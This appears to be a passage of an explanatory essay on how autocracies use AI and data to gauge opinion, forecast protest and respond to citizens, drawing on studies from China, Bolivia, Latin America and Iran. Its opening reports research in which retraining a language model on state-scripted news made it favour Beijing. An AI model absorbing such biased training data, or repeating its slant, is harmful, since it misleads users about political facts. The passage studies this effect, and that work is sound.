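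Censorship can also distort the model that writes the report. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Nature* that state-coordinated media in the training data change what language models say. In one experiment, according to Fortune (2026), they further trained Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen hardly any Chinese state media, on 6,400 news texts scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 such texts, a model that had called China an autocracy described it as democratic.

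If a ministry asked a model with this background to summarise 5,000 complaints about land seizures, the model might attribute the anger to misunderstandings or leave out the complaints that blame the party. This is speculation, since summarising letters about land is a different task from answering a question about democracy. But people who use Chinese models for work already run into similar problems. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts described using DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents and finding that it would not answer or got certain things wrong.

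A government can fix much of this. The state that makes companies restrict their public chatbots could order an unrestricted version for its own analysts, and many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and retrain them. However, an official would have to request a model that gives uncensored answers about the party, and might be reluctant to do so.

### Harari and his critics

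In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI would suit dictatorships well. Their desire to gather all information and power in one place was their main handicap in the 20th century, but he wrote that it might become "their decisive advantage in the 21st century" with machine learning to process what people say and do.

Farrell and two fellow political scientists, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. They argued that authoritarian governments struggle to produce good data, as well as to find enough people to read it, because officials manipulate any number that affects their careers. Machine learning cannot solve what is basically a political problem. Biased systems can also reinforce their own mistakes. This can happen anywhere, but autocracies have less open criticism to correct them.

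Opinion monitoring could easily create a feedback loop. Suppose the software flags a district as restless and the police make arrests there. Residents stop posting, the software records an improvement, and the police conclude that arrests calm people down. In a country with newspapers and an opposition, somebody would probably point out the mistake.

Farrell later called the 2022 essay a think piece whose claims were plausible rather than proven, and welcomed Yang's study as the first real test of a similar argument. The study supports the half of the argument about citizens who hide their views, but the half about officials who falsify numbers needs separate evidence.

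### When careers depend on the numbers

Wallace has written a book on how authoritarian systems handle data. A basic problem is that officials have a reason to inflate the figures that decide their promotions. If Beijing promotes county leaders for economic growth, they will report growth. Beijing can check their reports against a figure that doesn't affect promotions, such as electricity use. If a county reports 8% growth but its electricity use rises only 1%, the growth figure is suspect. But if Beijing starts promoting people for electricity use, some will waste electricity to raise that figure too.

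A department rated on public opinion can improve its rating by adding friendly posts as well as by deleting hostile ones. Suppose 1,000 people post about a mayor and 600 of the posts are hostile. If the mayor's office pays for 600 friendly posts, the hostile share drops from 60% to about 38%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Yang notes that programmers find it hard to tell paid commenters from real ones. A central ministry may therefore buy software to filter out comments that a district paid a company to write.

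In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that local authorities underreport incidents when leaders demand stability and inflate threats when leaders demand vigilance. The companies that sell the software also have reasons to overstate its reliability. The output can still look like hard data, and Anastasopoulos and Lian worry that leaders will trust it more than they would trust a nervous subordinate.

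In one case, officials seem to have corrupted an automated system directly. During the pandemic, a phone app gave people in China a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine them to their homes. In 2022, a corruption scandal led to a run on rural banks in Henan, and depositors set out to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling. Anyone in Beijing who trusted the codes would have wrongly concluded that COVID was spreading among the banks' customers.

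### Can a machine go round the officials?

In the interview with Truex, Roberts suggests that automation may reduce this problem, because a government could get information from a machine instead of from people with different incentives. The argument is speculative but has some force. If a water department marks 400 complaints as resolved, an automated system could phone all 400 residents the same evening and ask what colour their water is. No central ministry could previously have afforded to do that across China.

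Anastasopoulos and Lian would reply that bad input produces bad output, whether or not people handle it on the way. They are right about distortions that happen before the machine collects anything. An official who expects the phone call can visit the residents first and tell them how to answer. But officials at four or five levels of government used to be able to improve the story as it moved up, and a machine that sends results directly to the top removes most of those opportunities. It also gives more power to whoever runs the machine.

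Residents who lie to a local official about the party secretary will probably also lie to an automated system in Beijing. Automation should therefore help least with opinions of the party secretary and most with facts that residents are happy to confirm, such as brown water.

On the evidence so far, Harari was right that computers would overcome the problem of processing information. Language models can sort more complaints than any 20th-century ministry could have handled. Farrell, Newman and Wallace have the better case on whether the resulting picture is accurate, at least when it is based on what people say. A modern autocracy can probably learn from people's posts which schools, hospitals and water mains annoy them, and learn it faster than any earlier dictatorship, but it cannot learn from those posts how many people want it gone.

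### What people do instead of what they say

Harari's argument also covered behaviour, where his critics' case is weaker. If fear changes behaviour less than it changes speech, behaviour could show how many people are discontented.

Imagine that the leader gives a televised speech and the state can see which televisions are on. Suppose 70% of discontented viewers switch off, along with 20% of contented ones, who are merely bored. The share who switch off is then

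$$b = 0.2 + 0.5\,d.$$

If 20% of people are discontented, 30% of viewers switch off, and if 40% are discontented, 40% do. The share of viewers who switch off now distinguishes the two cases, which looked identical at the beginning.

The hard part is finding out what shares of discontented and contented viewers switch off, here 70% and 20%. A government could run list experiments in a few dozen towns, compare the results with what people there watched, and apply the relationship to the whole country. This may be the most promising use of AI for measuring opinion, because it could extend a small survey with fairly honest answers to every district, every day. But the estimates are accurate only if the relationship stays the same. If true discontent is 20% and a football match on another channel draws away an extra 5% of contented viewers, 34% of all viewers switch off and the formula puts discontent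 at 28%.

People may also find out what the state is measuring and change their behavior. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, viewers who know that the state is counting televisions can leave theirs on without watching.

Payments are harder to fake because they cost money. They would show a bank run, a wave of unpaid wages or families cutting back on meat, probably before anyone marched. But it is harder to tell from payments whom people blame. Someone who withdraws their savings may distrust the government or the bank, or may just be buying a flat.

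Movement data can show who travelled to a petition office or stood near a protest, but Anastasopoulos and Lian note that people respond by leaving their phones at home. Innocent habits can also look like evasion. Jennifer Pan, who worked with Roberts on the censorship studies, told Truex that on a recent visit to China she saw women everywhere in sun masks that showed only the eyes and mouth. She thinks most were protecting their skin, but the masks also hide faces from cameras.

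### Private messages and chatbots

People are presumably more candid in private messages than in public posts, so including private messages ought to bring $s$ closer to 1. The technology to collect them has existed for years. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes a 2015 finding about YY, a Chinese video-based social network. If a chat contained a word from one of three blacklists, the app sent the censored text to a server, along with the identities of the sender and recipient.

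But when a government censors private messages, they become a less reliable source on public opinion. A government that wanted to know what people really thought would let critical messages through and count them. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Law describes what happened when a WeChat user joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message stayed visible on the sender's computer but disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. The user posted about this on X, and another user tried the same phrase with the same result. Everyone who read their posts learned that WeChat scans private messages, which gave them a reason to be less candid there.

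Chatbots may be a better source. A person who would never post about unpaid wages might still ask a chatbot how to recover them, and people have no reason to perform loyalty when they have no audience. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that major services such as Baidu and Weibo have built DeepSeek's models into their products, so many such questions must pass through Chinese companies' computers. These questions would show what worries people, but less clearly whom they blame, because most contain no opinion.

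The same conflict between listening and censoring applies to chatbots. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a family trip to the Great Wall when the conversation turned to Mao Zedong and the whole chat disappeared, including the ticket prices. After this happens a few times, a user will avoid political topics.

### Cameras and quiet streets

A ruler can benefit from cameras without learning anyone's opinion. *AI-tocracy*, another paper by Beraja and colleagues, combined data on Chinese government contracts for facial-recognition AI with records of local unrest since the early 2010s. Government purchases of the technology rose after local unrest, and the increase reduced later unrest.

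The result is good evidence that cameras deter protest, which many rulers want, but not that the governments buying them understood their citizens any better. A city government that buys more cameras may even know less about whether residents are content, because it has fewer protests to learn from.

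## Can unrest be predicted and defused?

Police can forecast whether a city will have a protest on Friday much more easily than they can predict which resident will organise it. Many cities have a protest every week, so software has plenty of past cases to learn from, and somebody usually has to announce the date. Few residents organise protests, and those who do are careful under a repressive government.

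### Forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia

Protesters in Bolivia often block the main roads, and a month of continuous roadblocks costs the country an estimated 4% of GDP. In *From Seasonality to Semantics*, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) tried to forecast up to a week ahead whether a social conflict would close any of six major routes. Their system combines weekly and yearly patterns in past roadblocks with the headlines of nearly 387,000 news articles. They tested it on 1,762 days up to June 2026, and each forecast used only what was known the day before.

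One day ahead, the system had a recall of 78% (the share of roadblocks it warned about) and a precision of 51% (the share of its warnings that came true). There are roadblocks on about 40% of days, so in 100 days the system would give 61 warnings and catch 31 of the 40 days with roadblocks. A system that gave a warning every day would catch all 40 and have a precision of 40%, so 51% is a modest improvement. A stricter setting raised precision to 66%, but the system would then catch only eight of the 40. The 78% and 51% are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off for a warning using the same days they tested it on.

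Much of the predictability came from the fact that a road blocked today will often still be blocked tomorrow, which can be predicted without AI. A simple statistical model that used only the dates of past roadblocks ranked the next day's risk slightly better than the full system. Given one day with a roadblock and one without, it rated the day with the roadblock as riskier 70% of the time, against 68% for the full system. Predictions from headlines alone were little better than guessing. Adding headlines to the dates did make the predicted probabilities more reliable, and the language models that read them were small, so a current frontier model reading whole articles would probably get more out of the news.

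The uprising that brought down Bangladesh's government in 2024 was similar. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) found that machine learning models could forecast the next day's protest activity well once the uprising had begun. The strongest predictor was whether the authorities or other organised groups had used violence to break up a protest. The violence may not have caused the protests to grow, since police may use more force where a protest is growing anyway. If it did, the government could have made the next day's protest smaller by holding the police back.

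### What EMBERS caught and missed

The best-documented attempt to forecast protests in real time was EMBERS, a system built at Virginia Tech with money from an American intelligence research agency. In November 2012 it started issuing forecasts for ten Latin American countries. It used news, blogs, tweets, food prices and exchange rates to predict the date and city of a protest, the type of protester and the reason. An outside organisation, MITRE, compiled a list of protests reported in newspapers, and the forecasts were scored against it. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the third year recall was 79%, precision was 87% and the average lead time was almost ten days.

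These figures look much better than the Bolivian ones, but the scoring was more lenient. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) explains that a forecast could count as a match if a protest took place in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. Getting the city or date wrong lowered a separate quality score. That score averaged 3.4 out of 4 by the third year, so most matches were a lot closer than the rule required. Lead time was measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, not the day it happened, so a forecast could count if it came after the protest but before the newspaper report.

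Much of EMBERS's success came from finding public announcements of protests. A union that wants 10,000 people in a square has to tell them when to come, and software can read the announcement. When millions of Brazilians protested in June 2013, about 68% of the system's alerts came from a component that searched for calls to protest and converted phrases such as "next Saturday" into dates, which did not require gauging the public mood.

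EMBERS missed the start of those same protests in Brazil, which began over a rise in bus fares from 3 reais to 3.20. Muthiah and colleagues put them in a class of events with a known cause but unknown timing. Brazilians had been angry about corruption and public services for years. To forecast the protests, EMBERS would have had to distinguish this fare rise from the many other unpopular decisions that did not trigger unrest.

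Some of EMBERS's other failures came from the more mundane problem of reading dates. Mexican protesters chose 1 December 2014 because it was the anniversary of the president's inauguration, and they wrote the date as "#1Dmx", which EMBERS could not read. Early in 2015 the team switched to new date-reading software and translated its Spanish rules into Portuguese. The translation worked badly, and EMBERS failed to predict how quickly protests in Brazil would grow that March. A current language model would have no trouble reading the dates in either case, but it might still miss the importance of the bus fare.

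High accuracy in research can also be misleading. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), a review of the early research, describes one study of Latin American protests that reached a precision of 95.6% with data from Tumblr. But the review expresses doubt that models trained on periods of heavy unrest would do as well in a live system, which also has to make forecasts in quiet months. Some forecasters also leave protests out. ACLED records both political violence and protest and publishes weekly forecasts for every country, but its *CAST methodology* lists only battles, explosions and violence against civilians as the events it predicts.

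In China, organisers cannot advertise a march on a public website, so a system that relied on announcements would detect fewer protests there. It would still have some use, because most protests between 2009 and 2013 could be predicted from Weibo posts a day ahead, even with censorship.

A government that acts on a forecast can also spoil the evidence that the forecast was right. Suppose the software warns of a truckers' strike and the transport minister settles the dispute the night before. The strike never happens, so the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Muthiah and colleagues hoped for outcomes like this, in which officials respond to a grievance in time and protesters call off the event. But neither an auditor reviewing the record later nor a model trained on it could distinguish a good forecast from a bad one.

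### Ten people in a million

Police who want to stop organisers before they act need to predict what individuals will do. Prediction software gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which police respond. If that threshold is low, police harass many innocent people and make new enemies, but raising it means they miss some of the people they are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that no future AI will remove it.

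Their main argument is that when real threats are rare, even accurate software flags mostly harmless people. In a city of one million people with ten real threats, software that is 99% accurate both for threats and for everybody else would catch about ten threats. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a threat.

The general formula depends on the base rate $r$, which is the share of the population who are real threats. If the software catches a share $t$ of the threats and wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person is a threat is

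$$\frac{t\,r}{t\,r + f\,(1-r)}.$$

When $r$ is as low as one in 100,000, the result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, $f$. The table keeps $t$ at 99% and changes only $f$.

| False-alarm rate | Threats caught | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". They are right about the base rate, but better software can lower the false-alarm rate, $f$. At 0.01%, a list of the false alarms would fit on two sheets of paper.

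A second check shortens the list of names further. Doctors screen for rare diseases this way, giving everyone a cheap test and then giving a better one to those who test positive. If a closer look clears 95 of the 100 innocent people and keeps nine of the ten threats, the police end up with 14 names, nine of them real threats. Even 10,000 names would be manageable. At an hour each, they would take one officer about five years of full-time work, and a city of a million people has thousands of police. An AI agent could read the files for far less money.

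Police also seldom search a whole population blindly. Suppose that five of the ten threats are among 10,000 people who have petitioned the government before. Running the original 99% software on only this group would produce about 100 false flags instead of 10,000, but it would miss the other five threats.

The base rate alone does not make predictive repression impossible. A better reason to doubt that the software could reach a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is that a protest's leader may look the same in the data as everyone else with the same grievance. Suppose 500 unpaid workers all complain in private messages, look up the labour bureau's address and buy bus tickets to the provincial capital, where one of them will lead a sit-in. If nothing in the data distinguishes the leader from the other 499, no model can flag the leader without flagging all of them. A second check helps only if it brings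 in new evidence, such as an informer's report, because a reviewer who reads the same messages will make the same mistakes.

The leader may not know either. As the threshold model of protest illustrates, what a person does on the day can depend on how many others have already joined, so there may be no intention for software to detect beforehand.

The police also can't easily find out how accurate their software is. To tell whether $f$ is 0.01% or 1%, they would have to leave some flagged people alone and see what they did. If they detain everyone on the list, none of them protests that week, so the software looks perfect even if it flagged the wrong people.

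Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at finding someone the police are already looking for than at predicting unrest. After Nikolay Glukhin staged a one-man protest in the Moscow metro in 2019, the police had a picture of him and used facial recognition to find out his name, which required no prediction. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his privacy, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court.

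### When the state does not mind false alarms

A false alarm matters to a ruler only if the ruler cares about the person wrongly flagged or the people who hear of it. In Xinjiang, the Chinese state has mostly behaved as if it cared about neither. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system there that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor Uyghurs.

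Chinese government documents leaked in 2019, known as the China Cables, show what could happen to people flagged by a police platform. In one week in June 2017, the platform listed more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and detained about 700 more as criminals. The grounds for suspicion in Xinjiang included using a popular file-sharing app.

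It is very unlikely that 15,000 people were about to do something dangerous that week. The authorities had set the threshold extremely low and acted on the results anyway. A government can escape the calibration dilemma this way if it has enough camps and can do without the goodwill of a minority. This is not evidence that the predictions were accurate, because locking up so many people would probably have prevented protests even if they had been chosen at random.

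The party could hardly do the same in Shanghai, where it depends on people's taxes and cooperation. The dilemma is therefore most serious where a ruler needs the support of the people under surveillance.

### Do cameras reduce protest?

Police buy more surveillance equipment where they expect trouble, so the most heavily watched cities might have the most protests even if the equipment worked. Comparing cities with more and less surveillance therefore can't show whether it prevents unrest. Beraja and colleagues, whose study linked facial recognition to less unrest in China, used weather data to get around this problem.

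The researchers used data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared how unrest responded to weather, since some kinds of weather make unrest more likely and police can't influence the weather. The same conditions led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already accumulated more facial-recognition AI. Facial-recognition AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably isn't due to technologically advanced cities being calmer.

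When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. In the sample, that is roughly 18 more incidents and 0.7 more contracts. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when the analysis used only unrest that the weather could explain. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and departments with more AI later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

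This is the best causal evidence on the subject, but the unrest data come from news reports. If better-equipped police also kept more protests out of the news, the data would understate unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that local unrest has generally not been a target of censorship, which is hard to reconcile with King and colleagues' finding that censors deleted most posts about collective action. More convincingly, Beraja and colleagues also found very similar levels of unrest in figures from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster that Chinese censors do not control. They warn readers not to conclude that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

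Cameras can deter protest without predicting it, because a person who expects the police to identify every face in a crowd may decide to stay at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian think much of AI's power comes from this belief. They call it the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff can fail once enough people see the system make mistakes. Surveillance can also encourage protest more directly, at least in theory. In Nandong's model in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, people fear a well-informed government because they expect it to repress more. But if they also have access to public information, surveillance can give them an opportunity to coordinate.

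Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a rising number of protest incidents in China even as surveillance has become more extensive. This is compatible with the weather study, because cameras may prevent some protests while unpaid wages and unfinished flats cause more. Some of the rise could also come from better recording.

Other governments show the same buying pattern. Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China in years when they had unrest at home, and there was no sign of an increase beforehand. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. If the governments buying in response to unrest had been able to predict it, they would presumably have bought the technology earlier.

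### Whom to pay and whom to arrest

Rulers who see unrest coming can try to remove the grievance or the people who might act on it. Xu (2021) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that their choice depends partly on what they know about individuals. A ruler who cannot tell loyal citizens from dangerous ones has to keep everyone reasonably content, for instance with schools and clinics. If surveillance identifies the dangerous ones, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on the rest.

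Suppose a government keeps a city of one million people content by funding clinics, which costs 100 yuan per person a year, or 100 million yuan in total. Watching and detaining one person costs 20,000 yuan, so the same money would cover 5,000 detentions. If 1,000 residents are dangerous to the regime, detention is cheaper than the clinics as long as the police detain fewer than four innocent people for each dangerous one. If software wrongly flagged 1% of the city, the government would have to detain about 10,000 innocent people, and the clinics would be cheaper. At 0.1%, it would have to detain about 1,000, and detention would be cheaper. In this example, fewer false alarms would hurt innocent people by giving the government a reason to stop paying for everyone's healthcare.

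Xu tested the theory by comparing Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Spending on public security and arrests of political activists went up, while the provision of public goods went down. Xu concludes that better-informed dictatorships make their citizens worse off. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between counties, but it would be misleading if something else changed at the same time. For example, a new county leader who cared more about order than schools might have bought the surveillance system and cut the school budget in the same year.

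Governments can also aim benefits at the people they fear. Dibao is China's main cash payment for the poor. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), the political scientist Jennifer Pan found that officials had turned it partly into a tool of surveillance and repression by directing it to people they regarded as threats to order, such as former prisoners. This gives local officials a reason to visit recipients regularly and a payment they can withdraw if a recipient causes trouble.

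Giving Dibao payments to people who seem likely to cause trouble can defuse one conflict but start another. Poor families who see an ex-prisoner or a persistent complainer get money they were refused may conclude that the programme is unfair, and some may decide that causing trouble pays. Pan found that using Dibao in this way made people see the government as less competent and legitimate, and could provoke unrest among those who were turned down. An AI system that ranked residents by risk would help officials choose whom to pay, but it would do nothing about their neighbours' resentment.

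### Henan and the blank sheets

In 2022, officials in Henan tried to stop a protest by turning bank depositors' health codes red. The depositors were heading for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their frozen savings. The Chinese state could forecast this protest almost perfectly because officials knew the grievance and the destination. The banks also had a list of everyone affected, so officials didn't have to search the wider population for likely protesters.

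The health code let them stop each person on that list. The city later acknowledged that in June officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authorisation, and it punished five of those officials.

The health code trick kept people off trains for a few weeks. Then, on 10 July, about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying the smaller deposits. Predicting the protest had been easier than defusing it, because the depositors wanted their savings back and restricting their travel did not address that.

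The officials failed to foresee how everyone else would react. Hundreds of millions of people had accepted the same app as a health measure, and they now knew that an official could use it to keep them from complaining.

Carrozza and colleagues write that protests against lockdowns grew over several months that year. In October a man hung banners attacking the "dictator" from Sitong Bridge in Beijing. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue. Over the following days, people in several large cities came out to mourn and protest, many holding blank sheets of paper.

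The government could see most of what led up to this. Every long lockdown had produced complaints about food or hospitals, and local officials had been dealing with small protests for months. As with the Brazilian bus fares, the trigger was the unknown part. Residents of Shanghai and Beijing had no particular connection to a block of flats in Ürümqi until the fire, which made people in many cities angry about the same thing on the same weekend. Monitoring that sorted complaints by district would have been suited to finding local unrest, not anger shared across cities.

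On 7 December Beijing announced the biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. Police had already put more officers on the streets, and in the following weeks they detained or pressured some of the participants. Several said that officers had contacted them because their phones had been near a protest. Surveillance does this kind of work well, since the police were identifying people who had already protested rather than predicting who might.

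Anastasopoulos and Lian see the reversal as "threshold whiplash", in which a regime targets too many people, provokes a backlash and suddenly loosens its controls. The Henan red codes fit this description fairly well. The end of zero-covid fits less well, because the health code was meant to detect infections rather than dissidents, and Beijing was loosening a health policy. Beijing also had other reasons to loosen it, as Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge: the restrictions had become an economic and administrative strain, and the virus was spreading faster than the tests could follow. The protests probably brought the decision forward, but it is hard to say by how much.

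### Iran in January 2026

After the protests of 2022, which followed the death in custody of a young woman arrested over her headscarf, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke the dress code. This was a simpler task than predicting unrest, because an uncovered head is visible. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the system was already failing before 2026 because women kept going out uncovered.

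The next uprising started in late December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency. In January the protests reached all 31 provinces and drew millions of people, making them the largest since the 1979 revolution.

The state could see the exchange rate and the closed bazaars, and the cameras had been recording daily disobedience by large numbers of women. What the leaders expected is much less clear, because nobody has published the reports they received. They may have underestimated how quickly a shopkeepers' strike would turn into a national revolt. But they must have known people were angry, and an accurate forecast in November would not have stabilized the currency. Honecker, too, was short of remedies in 1989, as well as information.

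On 8 January the Iranian government cut off the internet, which made it harder for protesters to organise and for the outside world to see what was happening. Because sentiment monitoring does not work when people can't post, the shutdown also deprived the government of one of its best sources of information when the public mood mattered most. The government had evidently decided that letting Iranians communicate with each other was more dangerous than losing that information.

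The regime ended the uprising by force, using foreign Shia militias as well as security forces, who fired live ammunition into crowds. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, while the government's figure was a little over 3,000. Even the official figure shows that the state had not defused the unrest in advance by quietly identifying a few organisers.

Cameras may well have helped the police find protesters after the uprising, but during it the regime depended on men who were willing to shoot. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because the people who carry out a ruler's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. That may be one reason the regime turned to foreign militiamen, who would not be shooting at their own neighbours.

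## Do unelected governments act on what they hear?

China has a nearly perfect system for monitoring factory emissions, but about a third of the plants it covers broke the legal limits in 2019. Sensors at these 24,620 large plants, which account for more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions, take hourly readings that regulators and the public can see online. The system doesn't depend on residents risking a complaint or local officials passing bad news to their superiors.

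In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2022), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues used these readings to find out what makes regulators act. They randomly assigned the plants to groups and checked every day for eight months which ones had broken the limits. When a plant in one group broke them, a volunteer complained privately to the regulator or the company. For violations in another group, a volunteer posted essentially the same complaint publicly on Weibo. The volunteers did not complain about plants in a control group.

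Public complaints reduced plants' violations by more than 60% compared with the control group, and private complaints reduced them by 25%, according to *Public Participation in Governance Strengthens Pollution Enforcement*, The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study. The regulators had the same readings in every case.

The researchers also varied how popular the Weibo posts looked. A typical post attracted less than one like or share, so they added ten of each to half of the posts. This made regulators 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant.

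In the published version, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) argue that public complaints shift regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest over pollution. But a post with ten likes is a weak sign of unrest. Regulators may have worried more that their superiors would see the post, and the experiment cannot separate the two fears.

SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, attributes the earlier weak enforcement mainly to a lack of pressure from citizens. A shortage of inspectors does not seem to explain it. If it did, complaints about some plants would have drawn inspectors away from others, and emissions at those other plants would have risen, but they did not.

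### One letter, four versions

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment on county forums to test which kinds of pressure get a reply. They posed as a man who, like his wife, had lost his job. The couple had a sick mother and a schoolboy son to support, and their residential committee had told them they were not eligible for Dibao, the cash payment for the poor. The man asked the county to help his family get it.

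A quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this letter. For the rest, the researchers added a sentence or two. In one version, the man wrote that people around him had the same problem and that, without help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In another, he threatened to report the matter to higher officials. In the third, he described himself as a long-standing party member who had always followed the party's leadership. The researchers checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

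| Version of the letter | Any reply, where the letter went through | Publicly visible reply, where the letter went through | Any reply, all counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 32% | 21% | 23% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% | 32% | 31% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% | 30% |
| Party loyalty | 36% | 25% | 26% |

Where the letter went through, hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and threatening to tell superiors raised it by 8. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Expressing loyalty had no clear effect. The estimate is 4 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 10.

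Some accounts of the experiment put the normal reply rate at about a third and others at 23%, and both are correct. The researchers assigned the plain letter to 717 counties, but only 519 of them had a forum that accepted it. Those 519 counties sent 166 replies, which is 32% of 519 and 23% of 717. The higher figure is how often officials answer a letter that reaches them, while the lower one also counts counties without a working forum. Pan and Xu's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* gives "approximately one third" in the text and 23.15% in the data underneath, which probably explains the confusion.

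Most people who commented on the design beforehand had expected the hint of collective action to be too mild to matter. The hint also changed how officials replied. About 76% of replies to it were public, compared with 64% of replies to the threat to tell superiors. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply lets officials reassure all members of a discontented group at once, while officials who fear a report to their superiors would prefer to settle the matter quietly.

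Replying is a much smaller step than granting a monthly payment, and some counties only told the man that he had forgotten to give his address. The hint still raised the share of all counties that gave detailed information about how to apply, from 12.7% to 18.6%. But the family did not exist, so the experiment could not show whether officials would have paid.

The experiment also does not show how many officials would reply if they had no fear of protest. An official who answers a polite letter may already be aware that desperate families sometimes protest. The experiment measures the effect of slightly more pressure on officials who were already under some. The two threats may also work through the same fear, because a protest can ruin a county official's chances of promotion.

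### Polite letters to mayors

*Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (Distelhorst and Hou, 2017) suggests that fear of protest is not the only reason unelected governments respond to citizens. In 2012 and 2013, the researchers sent 1,225 letters to the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online contact page that nearly every Chinese prefecture has. The supposed writers included unemployed people asking about poverty relief, a migrant worker asking about the minimum wage and an entrepreneur asking about tax. None of these questions was likely to start a demonstration, but 43% of the letters received a helpful answer.

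In similar tests in democracies, American state legislators gave helpful answers 19% to 57% of the time, Italian bureaucrats 33% and South African councillors 22%. The comparison somewhat favors the Chinese mayors, because the average prefecture has nearly four million residents and a large bureaucracy, while a state legislator may have only a few staff. The questions also differed from study to study. Still, it is hard to argue that officials need elections to make them answer questions from the public.

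Prefectures with more strikes gave more helpful answers, as did those whose economies depended less on farming. Government revenue made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. The link with strikes fits the idea that unrest makes officials attentive, but Distelhorst and Hou prefer a broader explanation. In their account, governments answer letters to keep receiving the information in them, so officials have to provide better service where people ask for more.

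This theory implies that a government that can learn about brown water from posts or sensors has less need to reward the people who write in about it. The regulators with emissions sensors, for example, did not depend on citizens for information, and they let a third of the plants break the law.

### When complaints change policy

All of these studies concern officials applying existing rules, but complaints may also influence what a city plans to do. Jiang, Meng and Zhang (2019), in *From Internet to Social Safety Net*, studied more than 900,000 petitions on the Local Leader Message Board, a website where people can write to the party secretary or government head of their county, city or province. The website of *People's Daily* runs the board, so a mayor cannot simply delete an embarrassing petition as he might on his own city's forum. About 60% of petitions received a reply.

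To measure policy, the researchers used the reports in which local governments set out their plans every year. They used software to estimate how much of each report dealt with social welfare, which was about 8% on average. In a typical city, 155 more petitions in a year went with an increase of about half a percentage point in the next report. Dibao coverage also expanded, so the promises were not just talk. (The study measured how many people the programme covered and did not look at total social spending.)

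Rural residents' petitions about money had the strongest effect, while petitions about matters such as traffic and public safety had no clear effect. This doesn't show that officials ignored the traffic complaints, because a complaint about traffic is unlikely to lead to a longer passage on welfare.

Cities did not receive petitions at random, so this evidence is weaker than the experiments. A factory closure could increase both petitions and welfare. The result held when the researchers accounted for employment, economic growth and recorded protests, but they could not measure every local grievance. Officials may also have had mixed motives for expanding Dibao, which they sometimes used to monitor people they considered troublesome.

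### Beijing's hotline

The largest of these channels is Beijing's 12345 hotline. Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer report in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing’s digital citizen request system* that the hotline handled nearly nine million requests in 2020, while the city's Mayor's Mailbox handled fewer than 3,000. The city reformed the hotline in 2019, modeling it on the 311 lines of American cities.

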